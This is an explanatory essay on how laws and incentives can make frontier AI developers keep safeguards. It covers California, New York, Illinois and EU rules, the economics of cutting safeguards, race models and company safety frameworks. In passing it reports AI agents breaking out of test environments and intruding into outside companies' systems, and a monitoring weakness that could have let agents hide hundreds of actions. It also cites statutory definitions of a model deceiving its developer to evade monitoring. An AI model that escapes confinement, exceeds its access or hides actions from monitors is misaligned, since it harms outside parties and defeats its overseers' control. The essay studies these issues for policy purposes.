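# Enforcing safeguards on AI developers against strong commercial incentives

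## The rules, the companies they bind and what enforcement requires

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states passed laws that require these companies to maintain safeguards. A safeguard is any measure for keeping an AI system from causing serious harm, such as testing it, confining it, monitoring it, protecting it from theft or delaying its release. Most of these measures take money or time, and the companies compete hard, so a law alone does little to ensure that they keep their safeguards. Enforcement means anything that makes a company keep a safeguard it would rather drop.

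Halden, a hypothetical company, is testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Human reviewers watch the tests day and night, which adds two months to every release. Halden's nearest rival is two months behind, so the reviews use up its entire lead. Halden's managers think an accident is unlikely, but a law requires them to keep the reviewers. What would make them comply?

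### The companies and training compute

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The laws don't name any of them. The American laws instead use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, a little at a time, until its output improves, and every adjustment takes additions and multiplications. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's statute, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while a hundred thousand such chips running perfectly would take under twelve days.

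Compute is a rough proxy for ability, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas it can measure a model's ability only afterwards. Because training methods improve, a model below the compute threshold may eventually be more capable than an older one above it. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The statute also counts later rounds of training towards the total, which prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

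The second threshold is revenue: a developer above the compute threshold is a "large frontier developer", and carries most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must only publish basic facts about each new model, report the most serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Both states must also publish lists of the large developers that have filed with them, so each will have an official record of which companies count as large.

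The EU AI Act singles out models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could widely affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models on grounds such as their tested abilities or number of users. The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever its offices are.

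### Three kinds of limit

A duty of conduct governs how a company works, for example by requiring it to test its models, report accidents and secure its files. A company that does all this may build and sell what it likes. Most breaches are omissions, such as failing to run a test, and they happen inside the company, where outsiders can't easily see them.

A condition on release bars a company from putting a model on the market until the company meets a requirement, such as having an outside laboratory approve the model. A release is public, but it is harder to tell whether the company met the requirement. The condition also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally.

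A capability limit forbids building or training systems above a set level of ability or computing power, however careful the company is. Inspectors have to catch a breach before training ends, because afterwards the system exists and its owner can copy it.

Nearly everything in the four laws is a duty of conduct. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is formally a condition even on development, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people and includes no safety test. Crossing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations brings duties, but a company that accepts them may train as large a model as it can afford.

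### The four laws

California acted first with SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and in effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of its wording. In Europe, the main duties are in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act.

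| Law | Who is covered | What is required | Who enforces | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General sues; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
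| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same framework and model report; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General sues; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same framework and model report; 72-hour incident reports; yearly filing; yearly independent audit | Attorney General sues; the state emergency management agency receives reports | 1 January 2027 for the filing; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
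| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Notify the Commission; evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required one.

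The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states. That seems right about the laws' wording, but in early December 2026 only California's is in force.

The reach of the state laws depends partly on how they define catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or by evading control.

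The duty to report covers "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it up), counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are those in which a catastrophic risk comes true, or in which the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer may not have to report an agent that escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as long as the agent injures nobody and does not deceive the developer.

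All three state laws could also be preempted, meaning displaced by the law of a higher level of government. In American AI policy, preemption usually means federal law displacing state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it preempts any rule that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If Congress preempted the whole subject, the Illinois audit requirement would be lost even if no federal requirement replaced it. Floor preemption is milder because Congress sets only a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force.

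SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. All three states allow a company to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own reporting rule, provided that the state has designated the federal standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois will designate only a standard that includes independent audits.

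### The five links of enforcement

For Halden's reviewers to keep their jobs, five things have to be in place: a rule clear enough that a breach is unambiguous, someone who can see the breach, someone with authority to act on it, a sanction that outweighs the gain from the breach, and the political will to impose that sanction. If any one is missing, Halden can go unpunished. Modest weakness in all five is almost as damaging. If each were in place 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be in place together about a third of the time.

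If the law requires only "adequate monitoring", Halden could replace its reviewers with an automatic filter and declare the filter adequate. A prosecutor would struggle to say which requirement it had broken. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York raised a similar problem with the first text of the RAISE Act, which in her view imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

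Under the state laws, a large developer writes its own rules and decides how precise they are. It must publish a framework covering ten subjects, from security to the risks of using its own models internally, and it breaks the law if it fails to follow that framework. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. So if Halden commits in its framework to having human reviewers on every shift, dismissing them is a violation. But Halden can drop that commitment by changing the framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and none of the three statutes sets a standard that the justification must meet.

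Even if Halden made a specific promise, such as two reviewers on every shift, it could quietly cancel the night shift and nobody outside the company would know. Real AI companies have disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California alleges in its November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the state more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, more than the company had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the allegation is accurate, the state learned the number by investigating. Illinois has gone furthest towards closing this information gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the state's independent audits with the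 older reliance on documents that developers write about themselves. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not tie the fee to the result, though it still chooses and pays the auditor.

If an employee reports the missing night shift to an agency that can only receive reports, officials file the report and Halden carries on as before. Europe was in a similar position for a year. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff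 and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

If the agency can fine Halden, the company's managers will weigh the likely fine against the gain from dismissing the reviewers. They value two months of being first at $200 million. The fine is $400 million, and they put the chance of ever paying it at one in four. The expected penalty, which is the size of a sanction multiplied by the probability that it is imposed, is $100 million, so Halden would still gain by dismissing the reviewers. The three state laws cap their fines per violation, and their penalties for breaking the safety and reporting duties apply only to large developers. A company above the compute line but below $500 million in revenue has duties under these laws but does not face those fines for breaking them.

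Finally, imagine that the state's attorney general has the shift rosters, the legal power to act and a fine large enough to deter Halden. But Halden is one of the state's largest taxpayers and has hinted that it might move to Texas, so the attorney general sends a stern letter instead of suing. Such pressure is plausible. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that the AI industry drew $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. In budget projections, that money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, under consumer-protection and nuisance law, so a state can act against an industry it depends on. But very few people made that decision. Under all three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and in each of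 these states the attorney general is an elected politician.

In the EU, the European Commission decides how to enforce the rules. Its AI Office still calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice", even though the Commission can now impose fines. This may be good practice, since talks can fix a fault faster than a court case. But a regulator reluctant to use its powers would also favor talks, and outsiders will have trouble telling the difference until a company refuses to comply.

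## What a developer gains by weakening a safeguard

Halden's managers estimated that two months of being first was worth $200 million, and whether a fine could deter them depended on that estimate. A regulator who wants to set a high enough fine has to estimate the same value from outside the company. Companies don't publish what a safeguard costs them, but the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic give an idea of how a developer gains by weakening one and how much it can gain.

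### Where the gain comes from

A developer that weakens a safeguard gains mostly by earning revenue sooner. AI companies sell access to their newest models through subscriptions or per-use fees, and a better model usually sells more. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

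Some of that revenue would otherwise go to a rival. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post that relays a Wall Street Journal chart, compares what businesses spend on OpenAI and on Anthropic. OpenAI's share was about 20% in January, nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6, and in the mid-30s by early December. The figures are second-hand, and they come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, so its users can switch more easily than most. A bank that has built its software around one model would switch more slowly. But swings like this give managers good reason to fear a two-month delay.

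Some safeguards also turn away paying customers. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its revenue for the first nine months, which gives some idea of how much a developer can earn through lax screening.

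Revenue growth in turn persuades investors to pay enormous sums for the next training run. Anthropic's figures below come from its prospectus, mostly as summarized in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because an American prospectus must contain audited annual accounts but may leave later quarters unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and all its figures are unaudited. They come from the Wall Street Journal article, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

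| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion (press reports on an investor presentation) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion generated by operations, January to June | $45 billion burned over 2026 (projection, unnamed sources) |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion (company statement) |
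| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (Wall Street Journal) |

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The $80.7 billion net loss the company reported for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the business's performance.

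OpenAI's best-known figure is its "annualized" revenue, which adds a yearly projection of recent usage to the revenue from active subscriptions. It measures the current pace of sales, so it can be much higher than what the company has collected. Unnamed sources put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, had publicly given a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September.

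Slow growth hurts a developer because its bills are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus on one set of computing contracts, with SpaceXAI, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic owes that money whether its next model comes out in March or in May. The bill makes a delay harder to survive, even though the delay doesn't increase what the company owes.

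The rest of the gain comes from harm that other people bear, which economists call an externality. Suppose that dismissing Halden's reviewers raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and that the accident would cost Halden $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The expected harm is $420 million, more than twice the $200 million that Halden gains. But Halden bears only $20 million of that harm, so it still expects to come out $180 million ahead. In a milder, real case, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its model had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security testing.

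### What a month of delay costs

Suppose Halden earns $40 billion a year and its new model would add 10%, or $4 billion a year. Each month of delay then costs it about $333 million. Its managers put the cost of a two-month delay at $200 million, which would be right if the model added only 3%.

| Assumption | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|
| New model adds 10% to revenue | $333 million |
| It adds 3% | $100 million |
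| It adds 25% | $833 million |
| It adds 10%, but half of the extra revenue goes on running the model | $167 million |
| It adds 10%, and customers worth 1% of existing revenue leave for a year | $733 million |

The gain from releasing a model early depends heavily on how much the model adds, and managers can't be sure of that before launch. GPT-6 brought OpenAI a surge in sales, but GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, brought no visible increase by the end of the month. This is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 because two weeks is a short time and, as Gupta noted in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, OpenAI had mistakenly undercharged most users at launch. Still, a company that drops a safeguard to release early may gain very little.

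The table leaves out the company's value. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. If investors took a delay as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind and marked it down by just 1%, its owners would lose $12.5 billion on paper, about 37 times Halden's monthly loss of revenue. OpenAI would also have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount in its next funding round. Valuations can fall quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. That cut isn't evidence that investors would mark a company down for a delay made for safety.

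### When a penalty outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Under this condition, a company that cares only about money complies when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules.

The smallest effective sanction equals the gain divided by the probability of being sanctioned. If Halden's new model adds 10%, two months are worth $667 million. The fine must then exceed $2.7 billion if Halden has a one-in-four chance of ever paying it, or $13 billion if the chance is one in twenty. Doubling the chance of a sanction deters such a company exactly as much as doubling the fine, so inspectors and fines are partly interchangeable.

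Delay also weakens a fine. If Halden can earn 15% a year on its money, a $2.7 billion fine due three years after the breach deters about as much as a $1.8 billion fine due immediately. Meanwhile, Halden's gain grows with each release if it leaves the night shift unstaffed.

### Two rivals and one safeguard

So far the gain has been a fixed number, but it also depends on what Halden's rival does. Suppose both companies use human reviewers and each must decide whether to keep them. The units below are arbitrary, and Halden's payoff comes first in each cell.

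| | Rival keeps the reviewers | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden keeps them** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Halden drops them** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, Halden gets 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops them, Halden gets 7 by dropping and 4 by keeping. Halden does better by dropping its reviewers whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. Both end up with 7, although each would have had 10 if both had kept their reviewers. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how managers can sincerely want a safeguard and drop it anyway.

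The effect of an expected penalty for dropping the reviewers depends on its size. Without a penalty, Halden gains 4 by dropping them while its rival keeps its own, and 3 if its rival has dropped them too. A penalty above 4 outweighs both gains, so both companies keep the reviewers, earn 10 each and pay nothing. A penalty below 3 changes neither company's behavior and only makes both poorer. If the penalty is between 3 and 4, one company drops the reviewers and the other keeps them. At 3.5, the violator ends up with 10.5 and the company that complied with 4, so partial enforcement can leave the compliant company worse off than the violator.

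The same thing happens if the law covers only one of them. A strong rule makes Halden keep its reviewers, so it gets 4 while an uncovered rival gets 14. A company might therefore oppose a rule that its rivals can avoid, even if it would support the same rule applied to everyone.

Rivals that compete repeatedly can also keep their safeguards in place by each threatening to drop its own for good if the other cheats. With these payoffs, the threat works if each company values the next round at least 4/7 (about 57%) as much as the present one. But Halden has to notice that its rival has cheated, and a cancelled night shift is easy to hide. The threat also fails if the winner of this round expects to be too far ahead to catch by the next.

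### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a model from that last possibility. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's safety matters. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

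A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety. Safety therefore falls with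 more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking.

When μ = 2, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team gains by dropping every precaution. For this value and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
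| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities is dangerous here because a team can work out how much risk it needs to take. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3, because the runner-up then no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader thereby accepts a 70% chance of disaster. But with low enmity and little difference in skill, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, since a weak team willing to gamble is then less likely to win.

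The dangerous knowledge in the model is about who is ahead. The state transparency laws mainly make companies publish their safety practices, and the model doesn't include whether those are secret or public, so it isn't an argument against these laws. Published test results that reveal an AI system's abilities are closer to the dangerous kind of knowledge, but a company could give those results to a regulator in confidence.

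The model also has no regulator, no fines and no second race. Teams can't buy capability with more money, and they all have the same level of enmity toward each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and suggest a version in which teams respond to each other over time. Readers discussing the paper in *ai arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposed adding a government regulator, and one argued that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. I think that last objection is a good one, because safety in the model only slows a team down, whereas customers may pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files. The model also overstates developers' incentive to be safe, because a team counts a disaster as a total loss to itself, while a real company can leave much of the damage to others.

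### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulation can change who pays for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies in a supply chain. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine and sells the product. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The generalist then decides whether to take part and how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist sees the result and either adds its own investment or stays out. If both take part, they share the revenue, which depends on the finished product's performance and safety.

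Suppose that without any rule, the generalist brings safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach 5. The generalist realizes that the specialist must reach 5 from any starting point, so it saves money by stopping at 2. The specialist stops at 5, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule. Before the rule, the generalist had a reason not to stop at 2, because the specialist might have stopped early too and the product would have earned less.

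Laufer and colleagues proved in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this can happen across a wide class of cases in which costs rise with the square of investment and the unregulated companies would invest in both safety and performance. But a floor on the generalist alone doesn't backfire, and backfiring is also impossible once the specialist's floor reaches the safety level that the market would have produced anyway, which is 6 in the example. Well-chosen floors on both companies can even leave both better off because, as in the two-firm game, each can invest in safety knowing that the other can't take advantage of it.

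The three American state laws bind the general-purpose developer, so this result gives little reason to fear that they will reduce safety. It is a better argument against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use frontier developers' models. The result also assumes that penalties are strict and breaches are visible, and a regulator can't take either for granted.

### Reasons to keep a safeguard anyway

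Developers also have reasons to keep safeguards, because accidents cost them money and some of their people care about more than money. The best-supported reason is the cost of repairing a bad release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Anthropic would bear that expense itself, so it has a financial reason to test early. This incentive favors safeguards that find faults in the product much more than safeguards whose failure would hurt third parties.

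The risk to a developer's reputation is harder to judge. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so such warnings are weak evidence of what managers fear. In the same document, Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into outside systems. This may have deterred some buyers, but investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares a few weeks later.

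Large business customers have more leverage than the public because there are few of them. Five provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If two of them demanded better monitoring, the company would have to listen. This concentration of revenue is well documented, but it is a guess that large customers would use their leverage this way, and they would probably care most about their own data and uptime.

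Staff are another check, since a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Anthropic told investors that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel it wasn't living up to that mission. This seems plausible to me for a company that recruits on its principles, but less so for others. But many employees also own shares, so a slower release costs them money too.

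A stock-market listing forces a company to tell investors about its risks, but it also exposes the company to investors who want growth. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic's founders are unusually well protected from shareholders because they hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure allows him to keep that promise, but the shares have traded only since 19 November, too short a time to tell whether he will. Mowshowitz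 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

Finally, a disaster at one company could hurt all of them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The fear is reasonable, but it gives a company more reason to want its rivals restrained than to restrain itself. If Halden is one of five equal companies and an accident would cost the industry $50 billion, Halden counts only its own $10 billion when it decides whether to keep its reviewers, and it can't stop the other four from dropping theirs.

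## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

If Halden is willing to keep its reviewers as long as its rivals keep theirs, it could propose that they all promise to do so. AI companies have made public promises about safeguards since 2023, some to governments and some in documents they wrote themselves. Until California's law took effect in 2026, no American statute required a frontier developer to make such promises or set a penalty for breaking them.

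### The main promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society and build systems that help with problems such as disease. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

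At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Read literally, that is a capability limit, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

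Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in the month of the summit. The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

| Promise | What the company undertakes | Who checks |
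|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight practices, from testing to protecting weights | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; hold back a model whose risks exceed them | The company, which must explain what role outsiders have, if any |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Strengthen safeguards as models become more capable | A company officer and the board |
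| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards at two levels | An internal advisory group, the company's leadership and a board committee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Test for critical capability levels and plan a response to each | An internal safety council |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires |

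Each company writes its own framework, so two companies can reach opposite conclusions about similar models. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which required extra safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a particular attack. OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of those abilities. If both companies say they passed their own tests, a customer or an official therefore learns little about which model is safer.

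Ayobami also pointed to an apparent lapse in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's capabilities and limitations. Google had promised in Seoul to report these publicly, and it published a model card some weeks later. Nobody had the authority to make Google publish it sooner, and the Seoul commitments don't specify how soon after a release a report is due.

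### OpenAI's framework step by step

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, the company reported early evidence that one of its models might have reached the framework's highest level, so readers can follow the procedure through a real case.

The first step is to set thresholds. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

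OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model and supplements them with slower expert reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A good result proves that the model has an ability, but a poor result might only mean that the testers failed to elicit it. OpenAI had this difficulty in August 2026 with Astra, a then-unreleased model that it later sold as GPT-6. It said it could not "rule out" the Critical level, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress.

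A model that crosses the High threshold must have safeguards in place before release. One that crosses the Critical threshold must also have them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level so that it could work out further protections. For Astra, the company announced isolated test environments and monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training.

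OpenAI's staff describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews both reports and recommends whether to proceed. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board can reverse the decision, and its safety committee can ask for information.

OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree at any step. The chief executive can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards are in place, even though he is also responsible for revenue. The advisers have no veto, and the board can use its veto only if it learns of a problem and is willing to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI can also change the framework. In August it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

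The state laws described earlier make a published framework binding, but OpenAI now has two. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law, and it described its separate Preparedness Framework as including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If a court treated only the *Frontier Governance Framework* as binding, promises found only in the Preparedness Framework would remain voluntary. A company therefore has a reason to put its firmest promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

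### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on compliance with their eight White House commitments, using a detailed rubric and evidence from the companies' disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

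A company that gets a zero here may still guard its weights. Companies have a good reason not to disclose their security measures, since a detailed description would help thieves. But without disclosure, the government and the public can't tell whether a company is protecting its weights, and that uncertainty would help a company that neglected its security.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade companies on public documents and on their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or slightly less. No company did better than a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems far more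 capable than today's. The institute has a stake in the debate and chose what to measure, so the ranking is more informative than the exact grades. The experts might disagree with Anthropic about what counts as an adequate plan, but a gap of a full grade between companies judged by the same criteria is harder to dismiss.

Both assessments mostly score companies on what they put in writing, so a company can score well for an excellent testing policy and then give its testers four days to carry it out. OpenAI performed best on the White House commitments, but a 2026 pilot review by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The groups found these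 weaknesses by examining the systems themselves, which no one could have done from published documents.

### How promises loosen under competition

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself a way to relax its safeguards. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

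A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from Halden's rival, Halden protects few people by withholding it, and it loses customers. The clause also resembles the threat described in the previous section, where each company keeps its safeguards only as long as the other does. A rival that valued OpenAI's restraint might keep its own safeguards to avoid triggering the clause.

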